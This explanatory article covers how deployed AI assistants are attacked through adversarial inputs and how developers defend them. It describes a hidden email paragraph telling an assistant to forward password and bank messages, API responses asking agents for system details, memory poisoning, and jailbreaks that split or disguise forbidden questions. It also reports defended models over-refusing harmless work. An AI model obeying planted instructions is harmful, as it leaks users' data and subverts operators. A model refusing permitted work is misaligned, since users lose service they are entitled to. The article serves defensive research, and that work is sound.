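# Safety and privacy assurance for deployed AI systems: how operators guard against manipulation by adversarial inputs

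## How a deployed AI system works and where hostile input enters

Safety and privacy assurance for an AI system is evidence and argument that, under stated conditions, the system is acceptably safe and treats personal data properly. The operator is mostly responsible for supplying it. An operator is the organisation that runs the system for users, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a software firm with an assistant in its email product. Many operators rent their model from a developer, the organisation that trained it.

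A system in public use takes in text, images and files from people the operator does not control. Some of them write or alter inputs to make the system act against the intentions of its operator or user. These are called adversarial inputs, and understanding why they work requires knowing what happens between a user's request and the system's response.

### The parts of the system

Consider an assistant inside an email service. It can search and read a user's mailbox, summarise what is there, and send replies.

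The core of the system is a language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. On its own, the model cannot access the mailbox or retain anything from earlier conversations. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, provides that access and memory. Each time the model is needed, the harness assembles a single sequence of text, called the context window, and passes it to the model.

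For the email assistant, that text opens with the system prompt, which the operator writes and users normally never see. It sets out what the assistant is for, what it must refuse and which tools it has. The user's message comes next, perhaps a request to go through the morning's email and answer anything urgent. The harness may also retrieve documents that seem relevant from a company's files and add them to the text. It may add memory too, which consists of notes from earlier sessions, such as the user's preference for short replies.

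Then there are the tools. A tool is a piece of conventional software, such as a function that searches the inbox or one that sends a message, and the harness runs it whenever the model's output contains a request in the agreed format. A language model connected to tools, with which it acts in several steps, is an agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break its working cycle into six steps:

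1. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's message.
2. It may retrieve documents.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. It writes a tool call, with the name of the tool and the details to fill in.
5. The surrounding software executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the context window, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

Handling a morning's email may take a dozen turns of this loop. The system logs requests, tool calls and outputs so that staff can reconstruct an incident. An email assistant's logs can contain a lot of other people's correspondence, which makes the logs themselves a privacy risk.

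### Why data can pass for a command

Wang and colleagues sort the agent's inputs by how far a designer can trust them. The system prompt and the user's message generally count as trusted, while tool results do not, because they come from an environment the agent does not fully control. Document collections fall somewhere in between. All of these inputs enter the context window as one sequence, without the trust ranking.

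Developers label the passages in a model's input. OpenAI, for example, requires a format for its gpt-oss models in which every message carries a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. But the labels are also text in the same sequence. Training makes the model likely to treat a passage according to its label, but nothing inside the model guarantees that it will.

SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks similar to prompt injection. A visitor could type a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers stopped this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre rejected the comparison in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, and called systems built on language models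 "inherently confusable".

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives some evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. The researchers took neutral text of the kind found on web pages, wrapped identical passages in each of five role labels, and used the results to build probes, which are small models that read one property off another model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probes could only have learned to detect the label. The researchers then tested text whose style belonged to one role and whose label belonged to another, and found that the style determined which role the model perceived. Text written the way a user writes registered inside the model as user text, even under a different label, and gained the standing of that role. The position of a text, or a bare statement that what follows comes from the user, could also mislead the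 model. Someone who writes a web page or an email normally can't supply the genuine label but has complete control over the style.

An operator also cannot simply have the assistant ignore every instruction in an email. A colleague's message asking for the contract by noon is data, but it is also a request the user wants dealt with. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that existing benchmarks largely omit them, which makes any defence that works by suppressing what the agent reads look more effective than it is. A proof also shows that some attacks cannot be distinguished from legitimate requests.

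### One planted message

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that looks like a delivery notice. Below the visible text, the stranger has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, instructing AI assistants to collect recent messages about passwords and bank accounts and forward them to the stranger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, contains nearly the same example.

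The message sits unread until the next morning, when the user asks the assistant to deal with the new email. The model writes a call to the tool that fetches unread messages, the harness runs it, and twenty emails enter the context window, including the one with the white paragraph. The colour doesn't hide the paragraph from the model, because the model works from the text.

If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it next outputs a search for passwords and bank details, then a message to the stranger. Both calls are well formed and use permissions the user granted, so nothing prevents the harness from running them unless it has a rule about where mail may go. The model can then process the other nineteen emails and produce an accurate summary, in which the user sees nothing odd. The log contains evidence of the theft and another copy of the stolen messages.

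In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested the first half of this sequence in a laboratory in August 2026. The security company Forcepoint ran harmless and doctored emails through a single summarizer, with success criteria fixed in advance, and the hidden text took control of the output. The summarizer had no safeguards, so the test shows that this route is open by default. It did not measure how often defended products fail, but they have failed too, as Microsoft's 365 Copilot did with the EchoLeak flaw of 2025.

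Hostile instructions can reach an AI system through email, web pages, attachments, calendar invitations, images containing text and the output of genuine tools. In early December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool began to get errors instead of normal answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the responses contained English text written for the AI agent running the queries, with a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's operating instructions.

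The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's own domain. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text, as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. Nothing suggests that any agent handed over the data. Still, the certificate proved only where the text came from, and the case shows that a supplier's good reputation doesn't make its text safe for an agent to follow.

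Hostile text that gets into an AI system's memory outlasts the session. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a test on an agent called OpenClaw. Over a series of ordinary chat messages, a user with no special privileges filled its long-term memory with notes, until the agent ran a harmful command it had earlier refused. Businesses already use a milder form of this tactic. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases from 31 companies in which a "Summarize with AI" link also left a note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source.

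### Who attacks whom

Security specialists classify attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it, integrity when the system does or reports the wrong thing, and availability when the system stops being usable. The main kinds of adversarial input differ in which of these they damage, and even more in who attacks and who is harmed.

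| Kind | Who writes the input | Who bears the harm | What typically fails | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden | The user | Outsiders on whom the output is used; the developer and operator | Integrity | The user gets it to write messages for a fraud |
| Direct prompt injection: overrides the operator's instructions | The user | The operator | Confidentiality or integrity | The user gets it to print its system prompt |
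| Indirect prompt injection: sits in content that the system retrieves | A third party | The user, and often the operator | Any of the three | The delivery notice has it forward private mail |

The field uses these terms more loosely. Check Point Research describes direct injection as the way most jailbreaking works, and a single typed sentence can break both the developer's rules and the operator's. The more useful distinction is between attacks by users and attacks by third parties. A user who attacks has an account that the operator can suspend, but can also see each answer and try again with different wording. The stranger who sent the delivery notice has no account to suspend and often cannot see what the assistant did with the message, and the victim does not know that an attack is under way.

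The security property that attacks target most often depends on which attacks are counted. Of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. Those counts reflect what researchers found interesting to build. Among the attacks that Check Point Research reviewed in late 2025, the most common goal was to extract the system prompt, which is an attack on confidentiality.

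### How the problem came to light

The discovery that an input alone can defeat a model is older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks trained to recognise images would mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers called these altered pictures adversarial examples. They had to calculate which changes to make, and in the early work they had full access to the network's internals.

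An attacker could manipulate a language model with a plain sentence. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wondered the same month about a "prompt-injection attack" on services built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the name "prompt injection" that September and popularized it. In a typical, harmless demonstration, someone asked a model to translate a text that contained an order to write something else, and the model followed the order instead of translating it.

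Attacks on deployed products followed in February 2023, when a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney, by telling it to disregard its earlier directives. That month Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker doesn't have to be the person typing, and reported successful attacks on several models.

### How often attackers use it

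Attacks are hard to count because hostile text on a web page may never reach an AI system, and text that does reach one may have no effect. Most published figures concern text that somebody has planted.

Google released one such survey in April 2026. Its staff searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Each snapshot holds two to three billion pages. Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and staff then reviewed the results by hand. Much of what they found was pranks, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, and efforts to keep AI agents off a site. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and some others contained instructions to delete the visitor's files. None of these attacks showed much skill. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February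 2026, but Google published no absolute count, so the growth could be from a very low base.

The same month, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* listed ten hostile texts that Forcepoint had verified on live websites. They included step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, a command to delete a directory, and a demand for a poem about corn. Sewani regards the technique as actively weaponised, but the report documents no agent that paid, deleted or leaked anything. It also doesn't give the number of pages searched, so readers cannot calculate how common such texts are.

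For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 known prompt-injection phrasings. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Searches of two services that scan for machines connected to the internet brought the total to 15,387. About half of the initial matches had turned out to be innocent, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

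In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and only 1.8% were in comments and other material from visitors. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template is only a request for random numbers.

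Khodayari and colleagues also measured whether such texts work. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing them. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These numbers are reassuring for an assistant that browses at random, but they are a poor measure of the risk to the email assistant. A search for known phrases misses attackers who avoid them. More importantly, the sender of the delivery notice does not have to wait for a chance visit, because email lets an attacker choose the victim and write as often as they like.

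Figures from inside working systems are scarcer. Check Point Research, which sells protection for AI applications, reported in July 2026 that detections of long malicious inputs had risen about fivefold between March and May and were approaching 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. The company reads the pattern as a sign of indirect injection, because long inputs are typical of agents that pull in web pages and documents. That is plausible, but a detection doesn't prove an attack, and both Google and Sewani found that the telltale phrases turn up constantly in harmless writing about security. Check Point's report also repeats the 15,300 web injections and the ten Forcepoint cases, which should not be counted twice.

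Recorded incidents are fewer still. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents. OWASP explains that security teams work hard to stop the attack, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking. Operators can make a stronger case for spending on defences by showing what the assistant could do if somebody deceived it.

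### Who is responsible for what

No single organisation controls all the parts described above. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and divides it according to what each party can access.

In this division, developers assess the risks of the uses they can foresee and work to make the model more resistant to prompt injection and memory poisoning. Operators, whom the Forum calls deployers, confine the agent to a restricted environment, grant it least privilege (only the access its task needs), check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigations. Users choose the tasks and grant permissions, and broader permissions increase the possible damage. The websites and merchants that an agent deals with may be able to detect how much authority it has.

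For the email assistant, the developer trains the model to resist the white paragraph, the operator decides whether the assistant may write to an address the user has never written to, and the user decides whether to connect the work mailbox at all. The maker of the mail tool could also help by having it strip out invisible text before passing a message on. The Forum defines tool providers in its list but assigns them no particular duty. Elsewhere in the brief, it notes that some developers steer users towards directories of vetted tools and that an operator can test other tools in isolation first. After the Alibaba Cloud episode, the lack of a duty for tool providers looks like a gap, because a tool on an approved list can change what it returns from one day to the next.

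The brief is voluntary guidance from an association of developers, and it does not settle who is accountable to the user whose bank details have gone to a stranger. The operator will get the first complaint, and it can tighten permissions or withdraw a tool the same day. How likely the model is to follow the paragraph's instructions depends on the developer's training, which an operator that rents its model cannot redo.

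## Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers teach a model to resist planted instructions mainly through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the answer the developer wants. In ordinary fine-tuning, the input contains an instruction and the answer carries it out, so the model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear. The defences below add examples in which an instruction appears in the wrong part of the input and the desired answer does not follow it.

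### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the instructions given to OpenAI's models by their source. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output and, finally, tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits the higher-ranking ones. If the system message sets up a car-sales chatbot, the model should follow a user's request for answers in Spanish but not an order to sell a car for $1.

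For instructions consistent with higher-ranked ones, the team split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces placed at different ranks. They trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. To get realistic injections into search results, the team trained a second model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and rewarded it when the first model followed the injected instructions.

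This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. Writing the ranking into the system message without training worked far less well. However, the trained model wrongly refused more harmless requests in two tests, both full of requests that resemble attacks.

The team also simplified the problem considerably by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. An email assistant that followed this rule would ignore a colleague's emailed request for a contract by noon.

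*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking, where earlier published recipes had three or four levels, and makes the penalty depend on how serious a violation is. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training on ordinary chat logs reinforces the ranking even without special examples, because in those logs the model nearly always obeys the high-ranking roles. The protection depends on the role label, so if an operator's harness passes a retrieved web page to the model as a user message, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions planted in the page.

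### A separate channel for data

Slightly earlier, in *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) had tried to give language models a separate channel for data, as databases already had. StruQ has only two ranks, the prompt and the data, and consists of a front end and a specially trained model.

The front end is ordinary software that accepts the prompt and the data separately and joins them with reserved markers that no other text can produce. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, repeating until none are left. An attacker therefore cannot use a genuine marker to end the data section early and start a new prompt.

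The markers are useless unless the model respects them, so the researchers built a training set for that purpose:

- Half of the examples stay as they were.
- In about a quarter, the data ends with a second instruction, borrowed from another example.
- In the remaining quarter, the data contains a fake finished answer and then a new instruction, set off by invented markers, so that the first task looks complete.

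The target answer always responds only to the genuine prompt. Training minimizes a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on 208 tasks with a planted order to print "Hacked!". A fake finished answer with the genuine markers succeeded on 96% of tasks against an undefended Llama-7B and on none against StruQ. No hand-written attack succeeded against StruQ on more than 2% of tasks with either of the two models tested. General answer quality fell by about one percentage point on one model and did not change on the other.

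Automated attacks succeeded much more often. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a second language model keeps rewriting the injection, still succeeded on 9% of tasks with Llama and 36% with Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which needs the model's weights to calculate an effective string of characters, succeeded on 58% with Llama and 56% with Mistral.

The researchers attribute this to the training attacks being generic, while the automated ones were tailored to the task. For instance, when the genuine task was to run some code, TAP planted a line of code that printed the word. About two thirds of TAP's injections were closely related in meaning to the genuine instruction.

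### Training on pairs of answers

StruQ trains the model using only examples of good answers. SecAlign (2025) and its successor Meta-SecAlign, led by the same researcher as StruQ, also use examples of bad answers to avoid.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta-SecAlign builds a training example. It takes a user's instruction with its data and inserts an instruction from another example at the beginning or end of the data. The undefended model then writes the preferred answer from the original input and the rejected answer from the inserted instruction alone, so nobody has to label anything by hand. For the email assistant, the preferred answer would be a plain summary of the delivery notice and the rejected one a search for passwords.

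The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a general method for learning from pairs of answers. Its loss for one example is:

L = −log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x) ) )

- x is the input, including the planted instruction.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y when it reads x.
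- q(y | x) is the same probability from the reference, a frozen copy of the undefended model.
- β is a positive constant, 0.1 in the SecPO experiments. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference is enough to bring the loss close to zero.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each fraction compares an answer's probability now with its probability before training. At the start, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every example. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

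### The problem with the reference

Chen and colleagues argue that q is the wrong thing to compare with. In theory, training with DPO amounts to maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty is usually sensible because it keeps the model from losing existing abilities. Here, however, the training inputs contain injections, which the undefended model follows, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that the training is supposed to remove.

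Secure Preference Optimization (SecPO) starts from an ideal model, which would answer a clean input exactly as the undefended model does, and an injected input as if the injection were not there. Nobody has such a model, but its answers are easy to get during training. The trainer made the injected input x by adding an injection to a clean input c, so running the undefended model on c gives the ideal model's answer to x. SecPO therefore replaces q(y | x) with q(y | c) in both fractions and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

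Suppose the injection shifts the undefended model's log-odds between the two answers by 100 towards the rejected one, and training has so far reversed 50 of that shift. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ is 5 under DPO. The remaining push is σ(−5), less than 1% of its maximum, so training on this example has practically stopped halfway. Under SecPO the expression is 5 − 10 = −5, and the push is still above 99% of its maximum. Both methods correct the model in the same direction, but SecPO keeps correcting it on the examples where the injection had the most effect.

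On the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. SecPO's formal proof assumes a particular statistical model of preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that their answer pairs fit it. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly its measured results.

### Why training has to search for attacks

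Meta-SecAlign trains models on attacks from a fixed template. After this training, prewritten attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B on 2.9% of tasks, but an attacker with up to 800 tries per task succeeded on 93.7%. Researchers had been slow to notice such gaps. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimisation, while defenders still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

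Adversarial training partly protects a model against planted instructions by attacking it during training. Once the model resists an injection, training on it again teaches the model little, and each update to the weights changes which attacks still work. A fixed collection of attacks therefore becomes less useful over time, so the trainer has to look for new attacks against the latest version.

In the SecPO pipeline, an attacker model proposes eight versions of an injection, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response followed the planted instruction. The pipeline keeps the best version and repeats the process 30 times, for a total of 240 attempts per training example. In one case, the user wanted a program to find prime numbers, and the search produced a fake "validation step" that required an anagram of "fire".

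This took 18 hours on 16 high-end Nvidia processors for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the attacks found against Llama. They then tested it with three adaptive attacks that the training had not used. Two of them, Genetic and TAP, search for a working injection for each task separately, and PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 1,024 tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

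| Attack | Tries per task | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The highest rate for SecPO was 13.3%, against 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Those maxima come from different attacks, but the results on the Genetic attack alone are almost the same. The last two columns differ only in the loss, so they also support the argument about the reference. Average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, from 88.9% for the undefended model to 89.1%.

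The Qwen result complicates the case for searching for attacks during training, because the attacks had been optimised against a different, smaller model. Someone still has to run a search, but apparently not a new one for every model.

### When a bigger collection of attacks makes a weaker defence

An automated search for attacks can also get stuck. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools as sources of training data. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

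The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. Training on the larger collection also produced the more vulnerable agent in two of three further set-ups, which varied the model and the training method.

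He and colleagues suspect that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by reusing that trick. Both tools have a rule that encourages varied wording, but a tool can satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same trick. The model then trains on thousands of copies of a few tricks.

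The evidence for a general rule is thin. There were only 40 test tasks. The main result was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the gap in the other three set-ups was one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected model. He and colleagues also say they have not shown that repetition is the only cause.

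A larger collection of attacks does not in itself seem to make the trained agent less robust. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for a trick it has not used before, built the largest collection and produced the most robust agent in all four set-ups. A developer's statement that it trained a model on thousands of successful attacks is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the developer also describes how much those attacks differ.

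### Keeping the agent useful

An agent that does nothing is hard to hijack, and standard training in the PIPETTE experiments sometimes made models complete fewer ordinary tasks. One Llama model completed 40% of these tasks before training and as few as 15% afterwards.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents trained to ignore planted instructions fail. In one case, the user asked for a password change and told the agent to finish the job without further help. The original model used its tools to fetch the verification code and changed the password. The defended model instead stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the training data, in which acting on a tool's output is seldom the right response.

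RAISED uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy first invents tasks that require acting on something a tool returns, solves them, and writes injections for the tool results. The copy in training then reads either the clean or the injected version of each task. At every word or piece of a word in the solution, the loss is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities for what comes next:

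L = Σᵢ KL( q(· | cᵢ) ‖ p(· | hᵢ) )

Here cᵢ is the clean text up to position i, and hᵢ is the version that the copy in training reads. The frozen copy's probabilities are given by q, and those of the copy in training by p. The target is the same with or without the injection. SecPO compares against the undefended model's behaviour on clean input, whereas RAISED trains the model to reproduce that behaviour directly and needs no rejected answers.

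Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which they call SecAlign++, on the model Gemma-4-12B. They used two public sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn tasks can include legitimate instructions from third parties.

| Gemma-4-12B | Undefended | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 74.8% | 80.5% |
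| AgentDojo: user tasks completed without attack | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| AgentDyn: attack success rate | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| AgentDyn: user tasks completed without attack | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

The two methods are about equally secure here, but they differ in how much work the agent still does. Longer training can make the loss of ability worse. On another model, Nemotron, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a Python programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

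The loss is not universal, though. Dhouib and colleagues found that SecAlign++ caused no loss on AgentDyn with Qwen3.8-27B, and the results of the SecPO experiments with Qwen3.6-27B are consistent with this. An operator would have to measure any loss on its own model and tasks.

All of RAISED's figures are for prewritten attacks. The researchers also tried PISmith, but in most set-ups it never found a first successful attack to build on, and they rightly do not count that as evidence of robustness. Meta-SecAlign had looked nearly as good as RAISED against prewritten attacks.

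### What an operator gets from a trained model

The main advantage is that the protection is built into the model, so the operator has no extra component to run. The training applies on every call, including those in the middle of a long task. PIPETTE trains the agent to reason about each tool result before it acts, but this changed the average time per task by less than a second in either direction. The protection can also extend to inputs absent from the training. SecPO's examples were all text, yet the trained Qwen model also resisted instructions hidden in images. With such images, an attacker allowed 1,600 tries had succeeded at least 77% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

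None of this training guarantees protection, and a later re-test with adaptive attacks broke both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. SecPO's 13.3% comes from a harsher test than the email assistant would usually face, because the stranger who sent the delivery notice usually cannot watch the result and adjust the text 800 times. But the stranger could practice on a similar assistant first, and Chen and colleagues expect stronger attacks.

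Some attacks still worked against SecPO. In one, a user asked an agent to repair a programming environment, and a project file listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a required step. The agent made the repair but also wrote and ran the insecure code. In 75 of 140 successful attacks that the researchers examined on one set of agent tasks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

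Such text looks like part of the job. SecPO's training examples teach the model only to disregard planted instructions, not to pick out the instructions in an email that the user would want it to follow. Chen and colleagues describe this as an open problem. Commercial models also have trouble balancing the two. When Chen and colleagues tested models on AgentDyn without any attack, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of Opus's lower score to refusals of harmless work.

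## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

An operator that rents its model cannot retrain it, but it can check the model's inputs and outputs. The main tool is a classifier, a model that labels an input, an output or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. Ordinary software then blocks whatever the classifier flags. Developers also run classifiers on traffic to their own models. Anthropic has published the most detail about such a system, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

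### One exchange under screening

Suppose a user asks a Claude chatbot how to purify a chemical. A classifier first scores the message alone and blocks the request if it is plainly forbidden. Most chemistry questions are harmless, so the model usually begins to answer.

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classifier rescores the exchange as new tokens arrive. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger, slower classifier. If that classifier finds the answer harmless, the answer can still go through. Otherwise, the system stops it and the user gets a refusal or, in some newer products, an answer from a less capable model. Late detection may be useless because the system cannot take back text that the user has already read.

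### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of these classifiers. It starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted ones include purifying controlled chemicals. A good list of permitted content is essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking everything related to the subject.

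The researchers turned the rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A model with no training in refusal wrote questions across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless questions and answers, which they got from contractors instead of customers' conversations.
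5. They fine-tuned language models on the whole collection, one to label inputs and another to label outputs.

The output classifier learned to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it can interrupt the model partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One apparent success was due to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

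The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for general use. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bounty programme for this first generation found one universal jailbreak.

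### Judging the answer together with the question

Classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately can miss attacks that are easier to detect when both are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In one, the attacker split a forbidden question into fragments that looked harmless and had the model put them back together. In the other, the attacker told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The disguised answer looks harmless on its own, but is easier to recognise when the classifier also reads the message that set up the code.

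These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The loss varied so much between attacks that the researchers expected attackers to find versions with a smaller loss.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They compared it with the older design by paying people to attack both. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about half as many per query.

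The counts are small enough that, if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. However, the results for the more serious attacks also favoured the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The main drawback was a 50% increase in cost, because a larger model now had to read the outputs.

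### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes money. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

A classifier that can refuse requests needs a low false positive rate, but one that only escalates them can have a much higher one, because a false positive uses only a little extra computing and the user still gets an answer. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. It was about a third of the size of the larger classifier but accounted for 77% of the system's computing because it processed all the traffic.

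With some engineering improvements, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. The larger classifier was a newer model, which reduced compute threefold even without the cascade. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as before.

In the bounty programme, no single attack got answers to all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and attackers with better tools may do more.

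### Reading the model's own activations

Even a small separate classifier has to process every token from scratch. The protected model has already processed those tokens, and its internal activity contains information about whether an exchange is harmful. A linear probe extracts this information by computing a single weighted sum of that activity for each token. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that such probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size with almost no extra computation.

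For the token at position t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

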